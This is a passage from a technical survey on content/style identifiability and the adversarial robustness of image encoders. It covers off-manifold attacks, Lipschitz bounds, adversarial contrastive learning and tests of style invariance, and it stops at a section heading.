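Even perfect training identifies content only up to an invertible function $h$. This function adds no style information, but it can make content hard for a classifier to use. Suppose two content variables are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, and points are labelled by whether they lie in the right half. Let $h$ rotate each point about the centre by $360r^2$ degrees, where $r$ is its distance from the centre. The rotated points are still spread evenly over the disc, so neither alignment nor entropy penalises the rotation. But a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the centre is now right exactly half the time.

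A nonlinear classifier can undo the twist if it has enough labels. If the outermost points make ten turns instead of one, the label changes 20 times between the centre and the edge, and the outermost bands are about 0.025 wide. With 100 labelled examples, the one nearest a new point is typically about 0.09 away, so copying its label is little better than guessing. More flexible classifiers can help, but *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) cautions that a very flexible probe may succeed because of its own power rather than the representation.

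Trained codes are usually less distorted than this, and in von Kügelgen and colleagues' synthetic experiments they were nearly linear functions of content. Milder distortions still matter, as Nelson and colleagues found with microscope images of cells. They trained decision trees to detect genetic changes and tested them on new batches of images. For all six genes, rotating the code with ICA gave better results than rotating it at random, by 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both rotations keep all the information, but the trees split on one coordinate at a time, so the choice of coordinates affects how well they perform.

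Distortion can also make leakage more harmful. If the code is $c^3 + 0.1s$ instead of $c + 0.1s$, cubing squeezes content values near zero toward the decision boundary. The leak is the same size, but the ordinary error rises from 3% to 15%, and an attacker who sets $s$ to $\pm3$ can now make the classifier mislabel half of all pictures.

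## Why a content classifier can still fail under small perturbations

Even an encoder that recovers content exactly, with no leakage of style, can fail when someone changes each pixel slightly, because the result is usually a picture that the mixing function cannot produce.

### An encoder that is perfect on all data

Suppose that a picture has three pixel values, $x = (c, s, 0)$. The data manifold is the plane on which the third value is zero. Take the encoder

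$$g(x) = x_1 + 50x_3.$$

On every picture that $f$ can produce, the code equals $c$, so it contains all of the content and no style. But adding 0.02 to the third pixel moves the code by 1. If $c$ is standard normal and the label is the sign of $c$, a change of this size can flip the prediction whenever $|c| < 1$, which holds for 68% of pictures. With the encoder $g(x) = x_1$, an attacker who changes the first pixel by 0.02 can flip the prediction for only 1.6% of pictures.

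The two encoders give identical codes on all data, so they have the same alignment loss, entropy, ordinary error and error under the worst style shift. No test on unperturbed pictures can distinguish them.

Many small weights can have the same effect as the weight of 50. Suppose a linear encoder has 3,000 input coordinates that are zero in every training picture. The gradient for each of their weights is then zero, so plain gradient descent leaves these weights at their random starting values, typically about $1/\sqrt{3000} \approx 0.018$. An attacker who changes every unused coordinate by 8/255, choosing the sign to match the weight, moves the code by about 1.4. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move it by only 0.03, so a test with random noise would not reveal the problem.

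### How far a prediction can be trusted

A limit on the encoder's slope would close the gap. Suppose that for any two inputs, including those that $f$ cannot produce,

$$\|g(x) - g(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Let $m$ be the distance from a picture's code to the classifier's decision boundary. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the code by at most $L\|\delta\|$, which is less than $m$ whenever

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{L}.$$

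The prediction therefore cannot change within a radius of $m/L$. In the example, $L = \sqrt{1 + 50^2} \approx 50$ under the Euclidean norm, so a picture with $c = 1$ is safe up to a radius of about 0.02. With the encoder $g(x) = x_1$, $L$ is 1 and the radius is 1.

Only the ratio of $m$ to $L$ matters, because multiplying the code by ten multiplies both by ten. The distance between classes also limits the radius. If two pictures with different predicted labels are a distance $D$ apart, their radii can add up to at most $D$, so no encoder can guarantee a large radius for classes that look almost alike.

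A 32 by 32 colour picture has 3,072 values. Changing each by the usual budget of 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, so this bound covers every such change only if $m/L$ exceeds 1.74, which is a demanding requirement. Finding a useful $L$ is also difficult. Multiplying the largest slopes of a network's layers gives a valid upper limit, but ten layers with a slope of 2 each give 1,024, which may be far above the network's true slope. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so a picture may be safe well beyond its radius.

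### Why alignment and entropy leave the slope free

Alignment and entropy are both computed from the codes of training pictures. Let $\varphi$ be a smooth function that is zero everywhere on the data manifold, such as $x_3$ in the example. For any number $k$, the encoder

$$g_k(x) = g(x) + k\,\varphi(x)$$

gives every picture on the manifold the same code as $g$. Its loss is therefore the same too, whether training uses the exact entropy or InfoNCE. Yet its slope away from the manifold grows without limit as $k$ increases, provided that $\varphi$ has a nonzero slope there. The theorems' smoothness assumption doesn't help, since it requires a slope to exist but not to be small. Restricting codes to values between 0 and 1 limits how far a perturbation can move them, but not how quickly.

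Maximizing entropy also puts many pictures close to the decision boundary. If a one-dimensional code is uniform between 0 and 1, the boundary is at 1/2, and the slope is $L$, then a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can move a share $2\varepsilon L$ of all pictures across the boundary. With $L = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, that is 60%. Alignment would limit the slope only if the paired views differed by small perturbations.

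### Where attacks go when the manifold is known

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether real attacks leave the manifold of valid pictures. They rendered the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. Because they knew the rendering process, they could search for the valid picture closest to each attacked one. The closest was almost always the original picture, so the attacks had left the manifold nearly at right angles.

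Stutz and colleagues also attacked the hidden variables directly and rendered the result. This too produced misclassified letters, but they were significantly harder to find and looked rotated or reshaped rather than covered in noise. The researchers regard these mistakes as ordinary generalisation errors.

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) ran a larger experiment to measure how much of the damage occurs off the manifold. They trained a network on 66 million generated pictures to decide whether a drawn curve crosses itself, and they could recompute the correct label after any change to the hidden variables.

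The network classified 98.75% of ordinary test pictures correctly. A barely visible pixel attack reduced its accuracy to 12.86%. Attacks on the hidden variables, tried at nine sizes of change, never reduced accuracy below 94.8%. The mistakes caused by these on-manifold attacks tended to involve curves that were hard to classify, while pixel attacks worked on almost any curve.

Doubling the height and width of the pictures improved ordinary accuracy to 99.59% and accuracy under the worst attack on the hidden variables to 98.62%. But it also made the network more vulnerable to pixel attacks, so performance can improve on the manifold while getting worse off it. Kindermans and Staats also tested the explanation by adding random noise to the training pictures at the original resolution, which raised accuracy under the pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%.

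### Why off-manifold attacks are so effective

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) argue that training itself creates steep slopes away from the manifold. In one experiment, they placed points from two classes on a flat plane inside a three-dimensional cube, much like the pictures $(c, s, 0)$. The network's decision boundary lay almost flat along the plane, with shallow dimples that passed below one class and above the other, although a vertical wall could also have separated the classes. The shortest way across the boundary was straight up or down, off the plane. Shamir and colleagues suggest that steep vertical slopes make training easier, because the network can fit the labels while bending the boundary only gently.

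For real pictures, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures. They split each perturbation into parts along and perpendicular to the manifold, and measured how much of the attack's effect came from the part along it. They also ran attacks restricted to the manifold. The columns for a random gradient are calculated here from the numbers of dimensions, assuming that the network's steepest direction is random.

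| Data set | Pixel values / manifold dimensions | Effect from the part along the manifold | Same, for a random gradient | Distance needed along the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack | Same, for a random gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 784 / 16 | 8% | 2% | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 / 128 | 4% | 4% | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 / 3,584 | 2% | 2% | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

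Almost all of the effect came from the perpendicular part, as the model predicts. But for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the figures are close to what a random gradient would give, so they are weak evidence that networks are especially steep off the manifold. The number of perpendicular directions is enough to explain both these figures and why the attacks of Stutz and colleagues left the manifold at nearly right angles.

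In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that on-manifold attacks are more powerful. They restricted attacks on CIFAR-10 either to the 500 directions in which pictures of a class vary most, as a rough stand-in for the manifold, or to the 500 in which the pictures vary least. Accuracy fell to 12% under the first attack and 22% under the second.

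The two sets of results are compatible, because Xiao and colleagues compared equal numbers of directions, while Shamir and colleagues compared a few manifold directions with all the rest. Changes along the directions in which pictures vary can do more damage individually, even if changes along the other directions do more damage together. Adding a common pattern of variation to a photograph may not produce a realistic one, so the first attack may also have left the true manifold. The second attack alone, along the directions in which pictures vary least, cut accuracy from 92% to 22%.

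### Robustness on the manifold does not transfer

Another experiment by Xiao and colleagues comes closer to testing a content classifier. They used a generative model to alter pictures without changing their class, and trained networks to withstand these changes, ordinary pixel attacks, or both. The table gives accuracy under the stronger, multi-step version of each attack.

| Training | MNIST, pixel attack | MNIST, generative attack | CIFAR-10, pixel attack | CIFAR-10, generative attack |
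|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9% | 10.7% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Against generative attacks | 2.1% | 96.8% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| Against pixel attacks | 95.5% | 15.5% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| Against both | 95.7% | 96.0% | 49.8% | 28.5% |

On MNIST, training against generative attacks protected almost completely against those attacks but not at all against pixel attacks. A content classifier could fail in the same way, because its guarantee also covers only changes that a generating process can make. Conversely, a network that withstands pixel attacks may still be easy to fool by changing style.

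The strengths of the two attacks are hard to compare directly because the attacks had different budgets, and the generative one did not limit how much the pixels could change. It is clearer that neither kind of protection transfers, because the table compares the same attack across different networks.

### Attacks that use real features of the data

Off-manifold slopes may not be the whole explanation. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, distinguish attacks that exploit predictive but fragile features of the data from those that exploit quirks of one network, which they call adversarial bugs. To tell them apart, they trained four more networks the same way as the attacked one, but from different random starting points, and measured how much each perturbation changed the four networks' average prediction. A score of 0 means no change, and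 a score of 1 means a change as large as the difference in prediction between typical real pictures of the two classes.

| Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy of the attacked network | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks at the smallest perturbation size exploited quirks of the attacked network, but almost none did at the usual budget of 8/255. The leftover random weights in the linear example resemble these quirks, because another network would start with different weights.

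Content classifiers can also fail because of features of the data. Suppose hares have a faint texture that teapots lack, and every augmentation preserves it. An aligned code may keep this texture as content, even if people never notice it. An attacker can then use a small perturbation to replace a hare's texture with a teapot's. Removing the encoder's off-manifold slopes would not stop this attack, because the code is responding to a real difference between pictures of hares and teapots.

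Crawford and colleagues measured whether attacks affect other networks but did not measure whether the attacks leave the manifold. Networks trained on the same pictures could also develop similar slopes off the manifold. Shamir and colleagues did not settle why attacks transfer between networks, but suggested that the manifold's shared shape might help explain it.

### Measured attacks on contrastive encoders

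Experiments on encoders trained with paired views confirm that alignment does not provide robustness to small perturbations. In *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) trained networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, with and without labels. The contrastive encoder was 92.7% accurate on ordinary pictures. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, its accuracy fell to 13.7% with perturbations of size 1/255 and to 0.0% at 8/255. A network trained on labels in the usual way had 18.6% accuracy at 1/255 and 0.0% at 8/255.

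Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to how contrastive training spreads out the codes. Without labels, it pushes apart pictures of the same class as well as pictures of different classes, leaving less room between classes. The average distance between classes was 1.19 times the average distance within them, compared with 1.98 times for a contrastive network trained with labels. In the bound, the margin $m$ is small relative to the slope $L$. When they stopped the training from pushing apart pictures that probably belonged to the same class, accuracy at 1/255 rose from 13.7% to 19.3%. The increase supports their explanation, but accuracy was still low, so small margins between classes are only part of the problem.

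Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, disagree that contrastive training makes networks more vulnerable. They tested seven self-supervised encoders and one supervised network on ImageNet, and found that the self-supervised encoders were generally more robust on average across 34 attacks. But some of those attacks are weak. One changes a single pixel and reduces the supervised network's accuracy only from 76.1% to 73.3%.

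The results are worse under strong attacks. The table shows accuracy under projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the perturbation to increase the loss while staying within the budget. Çağatan and colleagues give the budgets as 0.25 and 1 without a unit. They appear to mean 0.25/255 and 1/255, since their single-step results for SimCLR almost exactly match those of Gupta and colleagues at those budgets.

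| Encoder | No attack | 40 steps, budget 0.25 | 40 steps, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 26.8% | 0.2% |
| MoCoV3 | 74.6% | 42.6% | 0.8% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 25.9% | 0.1% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 39.8% | 0.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 42.6% | 1.2% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 42.6% | 1.2% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 35.4% | 0.3% |

The training method matters at the smaller perturbation budget. SimCLR and MoCoV3 both use InfoNCE, but one does worse than the supervised network and the other does better. At the larger budget, which is still only an eighth of the usual 8/255, every encoder fails on almost all images.

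All eight are convolutional networks. Vision transformers retained more accuracy in the 2022 tests by Gupta and colleagues. At 1/255, a supervised transformer kept 27.5%, one trained with DINO kept 14.1%, and one trained with MoCoV3 kept 2.4%.

These experiments show that the usual training methods don't produce small slopes as a side effect. They don't test the theorem directly, because nobody has shown that these encoders block-identify content, and the ImageNet classifiers take their input from the wider layer before the final code.

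An attacker needs only the encoder, not knowledge of what the classifier does, to perturb a picture so that its code moves as far as possible. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports that DINOv2, a widely used self-supervised encoder, is "extremely vulnerable" to attacks of this kind. Lei, Yang and Zhang warn in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (2026) that such attacks on public encoders can still work after someone has fine-tuned the encoder for a new task. They cite an earlier defence that raised accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%.

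## Counting small perturbations as style

An aligned encoder ignores whatever changes between paired views, so an obvious way to make it robust is to treat small perturbations as one more augmentation. We would pair each picture $x$ with $x+\delta$ for every $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$, and require both to have the same code. An encoder that met this requirement exactly would resist every attack within that norm bound, but it would lose almost all of its content. Approximate versions keep more content and add some robustness, though they can also make a classifier rely more on style.

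### Why exact invariance collapses the code

Suppose that each picture is a single number, that the data are the eleven points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and that $\varepsilon = 0.06$. An attacker can reach the input 0.05 from both 0 and 0.1, so

$$g(0) = g(0.05) = g(0.1).$$

By the same argument, 0.1 and 0.2 have the same code, and so on, so all eleven points have the same code. In general, two points at most $2\varepsilon$ apart share a perturbed input and therefore have the same code. The same code then extends along any chain of points in which each is at most $2\varepsilon$ from the next.

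If we add a second class at 1.3, 1.4 and so on up to 2.3, the gap between the classes is 0.3. This is more than $2\varepsilon = 0.12$, so the classes can keep different codes. A classifier can still tell them apart, but the code doesn't record where a point lies within its class. If that position represented the length of a hare's ears, no later task could recover the length from the code. If $\varepsilon$ rose to 0.15, the two classes would merge as well.

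The paired-view theorem doesn't prevent this because von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that each observation determines its content. That assumption fails here. With perturbations as extra style, the observation is $f(c,s)+\delta$, and the input 0.05 could have come from either 0 or 0.1. The theorem's ideal code, which recovers the content from the observation, therefore no longer exists.

The theorem also assumes that the hidden variables fill a connected region. Since $f$ is continuous, the data manifold is also connected, so any two pictures on it can be joined by a chain of arbitrarily short steps. A code that is exactly invariant to perturbations up to size $\varepsilon$ would therefore be constant, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Such a code can preserve only content with gaps between its values, such as the class of an object, and the theorem excludes such gaps.

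The steps can be short in real pictures too. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the usual budget of 8/255 is about 0.031, so two pictures share a perturbed version if no pixel differs by more than 0.062. Lengthening a hare's ear by a twentieth of a pixel changes the pixels at its tip by at most about 0.05, which is within that limit. If every ear length occurs, a chain of such steps joins the shortest ears to the longest. Slight recolourings similarly join brown hares to white ones, so exact invariance would remove colour as well as ear length, even without a recolouring augmentation.

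### Chains in finite data sets

Chaining can be useful when only the class matters. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) uses it to explain why training without labels groups pictures by class. Strong crops of two different cars may both show little more than a tyre, so aligning each car's code with those of its own crops also brings the two cars' codes closer together. *Chaos is a Ladder* (2022) gave the first version of this argument, for perfectly aligned codes.

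The newer version allows the codes of two views to differ by up to $\eta$. It assumes that chains connect the pictures within each class, that augmentations never change the label, and that the number of comparison pictures is unlimited. The classification loss then exceeds the suitably scaled contrastive loss by at most $2D\eta$, where $D$ is the largest radius of any class, counted in links. With $D=10$ and $\eta=0.01$, the excess is at most 0.2.

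Without chains, alignment does not constrain how the codes of different pictures relate. Zhang, Wang and Wang give an example in which each picture gets a random code that all its views share. Alignment and uniformity are both perfect, yet a classifier built on the codes does little better than guessing. *Perfect Alignment May be Poisonous to Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) recounts the objection that overlapping views are quite rare in practice, even with strong augmentations. Small perturbations create much less overlap than crops, so a finite training set may contain few chains or none. In that case, what the code keeps depends on how the network generalises between training pictures.

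In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) built features directly from such chains. They link data points within a chosen distance of each other, then look for a feature that varies across the data set but changes as little as possible along the links. In their example, points in the same cluster are at most $4\varepsilon$ apart, points in different clusters are at least $10\varepsilon$ apart, and links join points within $6\varepsilon$. Moving every point by up to $\varepsilon$ changes each distance by at most $2\varepsilon$, so it neither breaks a link within a cluster nor creates one between clusters. The feature takes one value on each cluster and is perfectly robust to these perturbations.

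They also prove a partial converse, that under certain conditions no robust feature exists if this construction gives none. The conditions would usually require an extremely large data set, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest. After removing one outlier, they found a correlation of 0.52 between their robustness bound and the measured robustness of trained networks across the 45 pairs of digits in MNIST.

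### How far apart classes lie in real images

A chain from one class to another must contain at least one link between pictures with different labels, so the smallest distance between classes shows whether such a chain exists. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this distance on four data sets as the largest difference in any pixel value.

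| Data set | Usual budget $\varepsilon$ | Longest possible link, $2\varepsilon$ | Smallest distance between classes, training set | Smallest distance from a test picture to another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

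Every distance is longer than the longest possible link, once we set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy pictures in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier that assigns each input to the class containing the nearest point is then perfectly accurate and robust on the data. If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, a perturbation smaller than $r$ cannot bring a picture closer to another class than to its own. The classifier's scores change gradually with the input, and only the label has to stay constant under such a perturbation.

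Exact invariance of the code is more fragile. If chains connected all the pictures within each class, a single picture with two labels would merge two classes. *OCCAM* (2024) found 4 duplicates with conflicting labels among 40,000 pictures from Tiny ImageNet, 3 among 20,000 from CIFAR-100, 8 among 40,000 from ImageNet and none in CIFAR-10. Adding data can also reduce the smallest distance between classes but never increase it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying classes may be closer together than their samples, but expect pictures that close to another class to be rare.

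*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) proves that as images get larger, almost every image in a class lies very close to some image outside it, relative to the typical distance between two random images. This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' results, because the proof covers every possible grid of pixels, while they measured distances among photographs and digits that people had collected.

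Training may not find a robust classifier even when one exists. Yang and colleagues found that robust training methods did much better on training pictures than on new ones. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 was best when training perturbations were less than a fifth of the size that class separation would suggest. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks with enough data to learn an accurate classifier but not a robust one, even though a perfectly robust one exists.

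### Ignoring too much

A classifier can also fail by giving the same answer when the correct answer has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied this failure with an invertible network that splits each picture into the 1,000 class scores and a remainder that the final classifier ignores. They combined the scores of one ImageNet picture with the remainder of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first.

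The network's error rate on ordinary pictures was 29.5%, similar to that of standard networks of the time. An optimisation-based version of the attack also worked on an ordinary, non-invertible network. Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the usual training loss, which doesn't reward a network for using more evidence once a few features predict the label. If ears alone identify every hare in the training set, a network can ignore the rest of the animal. They propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the information the network ignores, and training the network to make that classifier fail.

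*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that robustness to small perturbations can cause the same failure. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that makes people assign a picture to a different class. If a classifier's output stays constover a radius larger than $\varepsilon^*$ around the picture, it must be wrong about the changed picture. Keeping the radius below $\varepsilon^*$ avoids this error, but larger changes that people consider irrelevant may still fool the classifier.

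No radius avoids both errors, because pixel distance doesn't match human judgement. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes a photograph by a Euclidean distance of 19, the same as adding barely visible random noise. They also prove that constructing a distance that always matches human judgement is as hard as the classification task itself.

They tested this on MNIST with a model that other researchers had certified, using a proof that for 87% of test digits the model's label was correct and would stay the same under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. One of them edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit, and 40 people labelled the results. For 88% of the edited digits, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The certified model matched the human label on only 12% of the edited digits. The proof was correct,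 but it guaranteed the original label even for images that people now saw as a different digit.

Less robust models agreed with people more often. An automated attack changed 100 digits by up to 0.3, and people gave new labels to about a fifth of them. On this small sample, an undefended network agreed with the new labels 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist changes of that size never did.

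These results also limit what we can conclude from class separation. The MNIST classes are 0.737 apart, so the theorem of Yang and colleagues implies that some classifier is both perfect on the data and robust to changes of 0.3. But hand edits of that size led people to relabel 26% of digits, and such a classifier would be wrong about all the relabelled digits. The measured distances don't reflect these errors because the edited digits are not in the data set. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an unlimited supply of MNIST's centred, straightened digits might not contain them.

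The usual budget for colour photographs is much smaller, but attacks within it can still change what a picture shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used three people and GPT-4 to check 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures and classed 727 as invalid. The attack had hidden the labelled object in some of these and added signs of a different one in others. An encoder that had to ignore every change within the budget would have to ignore these changes too.

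### What approximate invariance achieves

Requiring only approximate invariance avoids the collapse. In the one-dimensional example, the code $g(x)=x$ changes by at most 0.06 under attack but ranges from 0 to 1 within the first class, so it preserves position with little loss. Approximate invariance can therefore preserve content that changes the picture by much more than $\varepsilon$.

Adversarial contrastive learning puts this into practice. For each pair of views, the attacker looks for the perturbations that make the contrastive loss largest, and the encoder learns to reduce that loss:

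$$\min_g\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\;\|\tilde\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L_{\text{contrast}}(x+\delta,\; \tilde x+\tilde\delta)\Big].$$

Most methods add the ordinary contrastive loss. Spreading the codes apart conflicts with keeping them stable, so these methods reach a compromise between the two instead of exact invariance.

Counting small perturbations as style helps considerably. The contrastive encoder that Gupta and colleagues tested had zero accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. ACL, an early adversarial method, reached 37.6%, although training with labels and perturbations reached 46.2%. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, trace the gap to strong augmentations. Some CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes contain solid black or white areas, and small crops of them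 can be identical. The smallest distance between classes then falls almost to zero, and the perturbed views of different classes mix.

Weaker augmentations remove this overlap but also make the code less useful for classification. Halving their strength raised accuracy under attack only to 41.8%. Luo and colleagues' method, DynACL, starts with strong augmentations and gradually weakens them during training. With a further round of training on labels obtained by clustering, it reached 46.5%, slightly better than the basic method that uses real labels.

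Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, tried to improve robustness by removing style more thoroughly. They make the same assumptions about content, style and label as *CausalAdv*. They take two augmentations of a picture and perturb each one. They then measure how closely each perturbed version matches both the original picture and the unperturbed augmentation, relative to other pictures in the batch. Their regulariser penalises differences between the two augmentations on these measurements. A second penalty does the same without perturbations.

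The table shows results for linear classifiers trained on fixed codes, with AutoAttack at 8/255 as the attack.

| Data set | Method | Accuracy under attack, without → with the penalties | Ordinary accuracy, without → with the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ACL | 37.39% → 38.89% | 78.27% → 80.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | DynACL | 45.05% → 45.17% | 75.39% → 78.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | ACL | 15.78% → 16.14% | 45.70% → 49.75% |
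| CIFAR-100 | DynACL | 19.31% → 20.45% | 45.67% → 46.84% |
| STL-10 | ACL | 35.80% → 36.94% | 67.90% → 68.91% |
| STL-10 | DynACL | 46.49% → 47.66% | 69.59% → 72.30% |

The penalties improved every result, but accuracy under attack rose by at most 1.5 percentage points, while ordinary accuracy rose by up to 4. With ACL on CIFAR-10, accuracy on severely corrupted pictures, such as noisy or blurred ones, also rose by 1.5 points. If dependence on style were the main cause of vulnerability to small perturbations, we would expect a larger gain in accuracy under attack. But the penalties may not have removed all style, so this is only moderate evidence against that explanation.

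### Why robustness to perturbations can increase reliance on style

Training against perturbations favours features that are hard to change, whether or not they are content. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, one feature equals 0.5 or $-0.5$ and determines the correct label. Another equals 1 or $-1$ and almost always agrees with the label in the data set, but has little to do with the label elsewhere. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first but not the second. A classifier that follows the second feature therefore looks very robust on the data set, even though it relies on style instead of content.

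Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed this effect in linear regression. As an illustration, suppose that $x_1$ is content, $x_2$ is style, and $x_2 = x_1$ throughout the training data. The predictors $x_1$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$ are then equally accurate. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of $\varepsilon$ can change the first predictor's output by $\varepsilon$ but the second's by only about $0.71\varepsilon$, because the attacker must split the budget between two features. Adversarial training therefore favours the second predictor, which uses style. If the relation later reverses, so that $x_2=-x_1$, that predictor always outputs zero.

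If each feature can change by at most $\varepsilon$, both predictors can move by up to $\varepsilon$, so using style brings no advantage. But if style has a larger scale, such as $x_2 = 2x_1$, the predictor $x_2/2$ moves by at most $\varepsilon/2$. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, where adversarial training increased reliance on style under Euclidean budgets, but under per-feature budgets only when style had the larger scale.

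They then tested 20 ImageNet networks trained to resist perturbations, half with Euclidean budgets and half with per-pixel budgets. One test moved objects onto new backgrounds, either from the same class or chosen at random. For an ordinary ResNet-50, random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 9.7% relative to same-class backgrounds. For a ResNet-50 trained with a large Euclidean budget, the drop was 18.9%. Nine of the ten networks with Euclidean budgets, and five of the ten with per-pixel budgets, had larger drops than their ordinary counterparts.

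The adversarially trained networks also lost more accuracy on photographs of household objects in unusual settings and positions than their lower accuracy on ImageNet would explain. They showed no such extra loss on pictures with noise or blur, which leave the relation between object and background intact.

Moayeri and colleagues also added a slight red tint to half of the CIFAR-10 classes and a green tint to the other half, with some exceptions. The more consistently the tint matched the class, the more accurate the trained networks were under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same pattern. Using style therefore made these networks more robust to small perturbations. The causal account in *CausalAdv*, in which this vulnerability comes from correlations between style and label, can be only part of the explanation.

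Randomising style during adversarial training should counter the effect, since a feature that no longer predicts the label is useless even if it is hard to change. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST by rotating and shifting digits before perturbing them. The networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network. For photographs, Luo and colleagues had to weaken the strong augmentations that remove style to gain adversarial robustness. Weakening them late in training may let some style back into the code, so it is worth measuring robustness to style shifts again at the end of their schedule.

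## Testing whether a trained classifier ignores style

Style can get back into a code in many ways that no theorem rules out, so a claim that a classifier ignores style needs test results behind it. These six steps check such a claim:

1. Name the signal that separates content from style, such as paired views, captions or labels.
2. Check the assumptions behind that signal against the data.
3. Change the style of test examples while holding content fixed, and measure how the predictions move.
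4. Search for the style that does the most damage to each example.
5. Attack with norm-bounded perturbations designed for this particular defence.
6. Retrain the system without the component that separates content from style, and see how much robustness remains.

Some claims fail at the first step because they rely on something that isn't a signal. A causal graph, for example, represents content and style as different variables but gives the learner no way to tell them apart.

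### Changing style with content held fixed

The best test pairs are real photographs or renderings, such as one object photographed under several lamps or one scene rendered in several colours. For text, people can rewrite a passage in another register. Other people should then confirm that the correct label has not changed.

The basic measurement is the flip rate, the share of examples whose predicted label changes when they are restyled. A classifier that always predicts "hare" has a flip rate of zero, so accuracy on the restyled examples matters too. A small test can't rule out a low but nonzero flip rate. Even if none of 300 independent examples flips, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

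Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (2026) found in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* that using a generative model to restyle the pictures is risky. They audited models that split a picture into a content code and a style code and then rebuild it from both. Training pushes the style codes, taken over all pictures, towards a standard normal distribution. A good match does not prove that the style code contains no class information, though practitioners often treat it as proof.

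A style code can be exactly standard normal over all pictures and still reveal the class. For example, it could be positive for every hare and negative for every teapot. In five models trained on MNIST digits, a linear classifier recovered the digit from the style code with 74–100% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. Bach and colleagues then varied six design choices of their main model one at a time, including the size of the style code. The accuracy never fell below 92.6% on MNIST or 44.0% on CIFAR-10.

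They also combined the content code of one digit with the style code of a different digit. An independent classifier assigned 96.5% of the resulting pictures to the digit that had supplied the style. Restyling a 3 with the style code of a 7 would therefore often produce a 7. A perfect content classifier would label that picture a 7, and the test would wrongly count this as a failure.

In this audit, the style code contained class information, the reverse of leakage. The main model's content codes formed clusters that matched the digits with 99.15% accuracy, but the audit does not show whether those codes change with style.

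### Why predicting style from the code is a poor test

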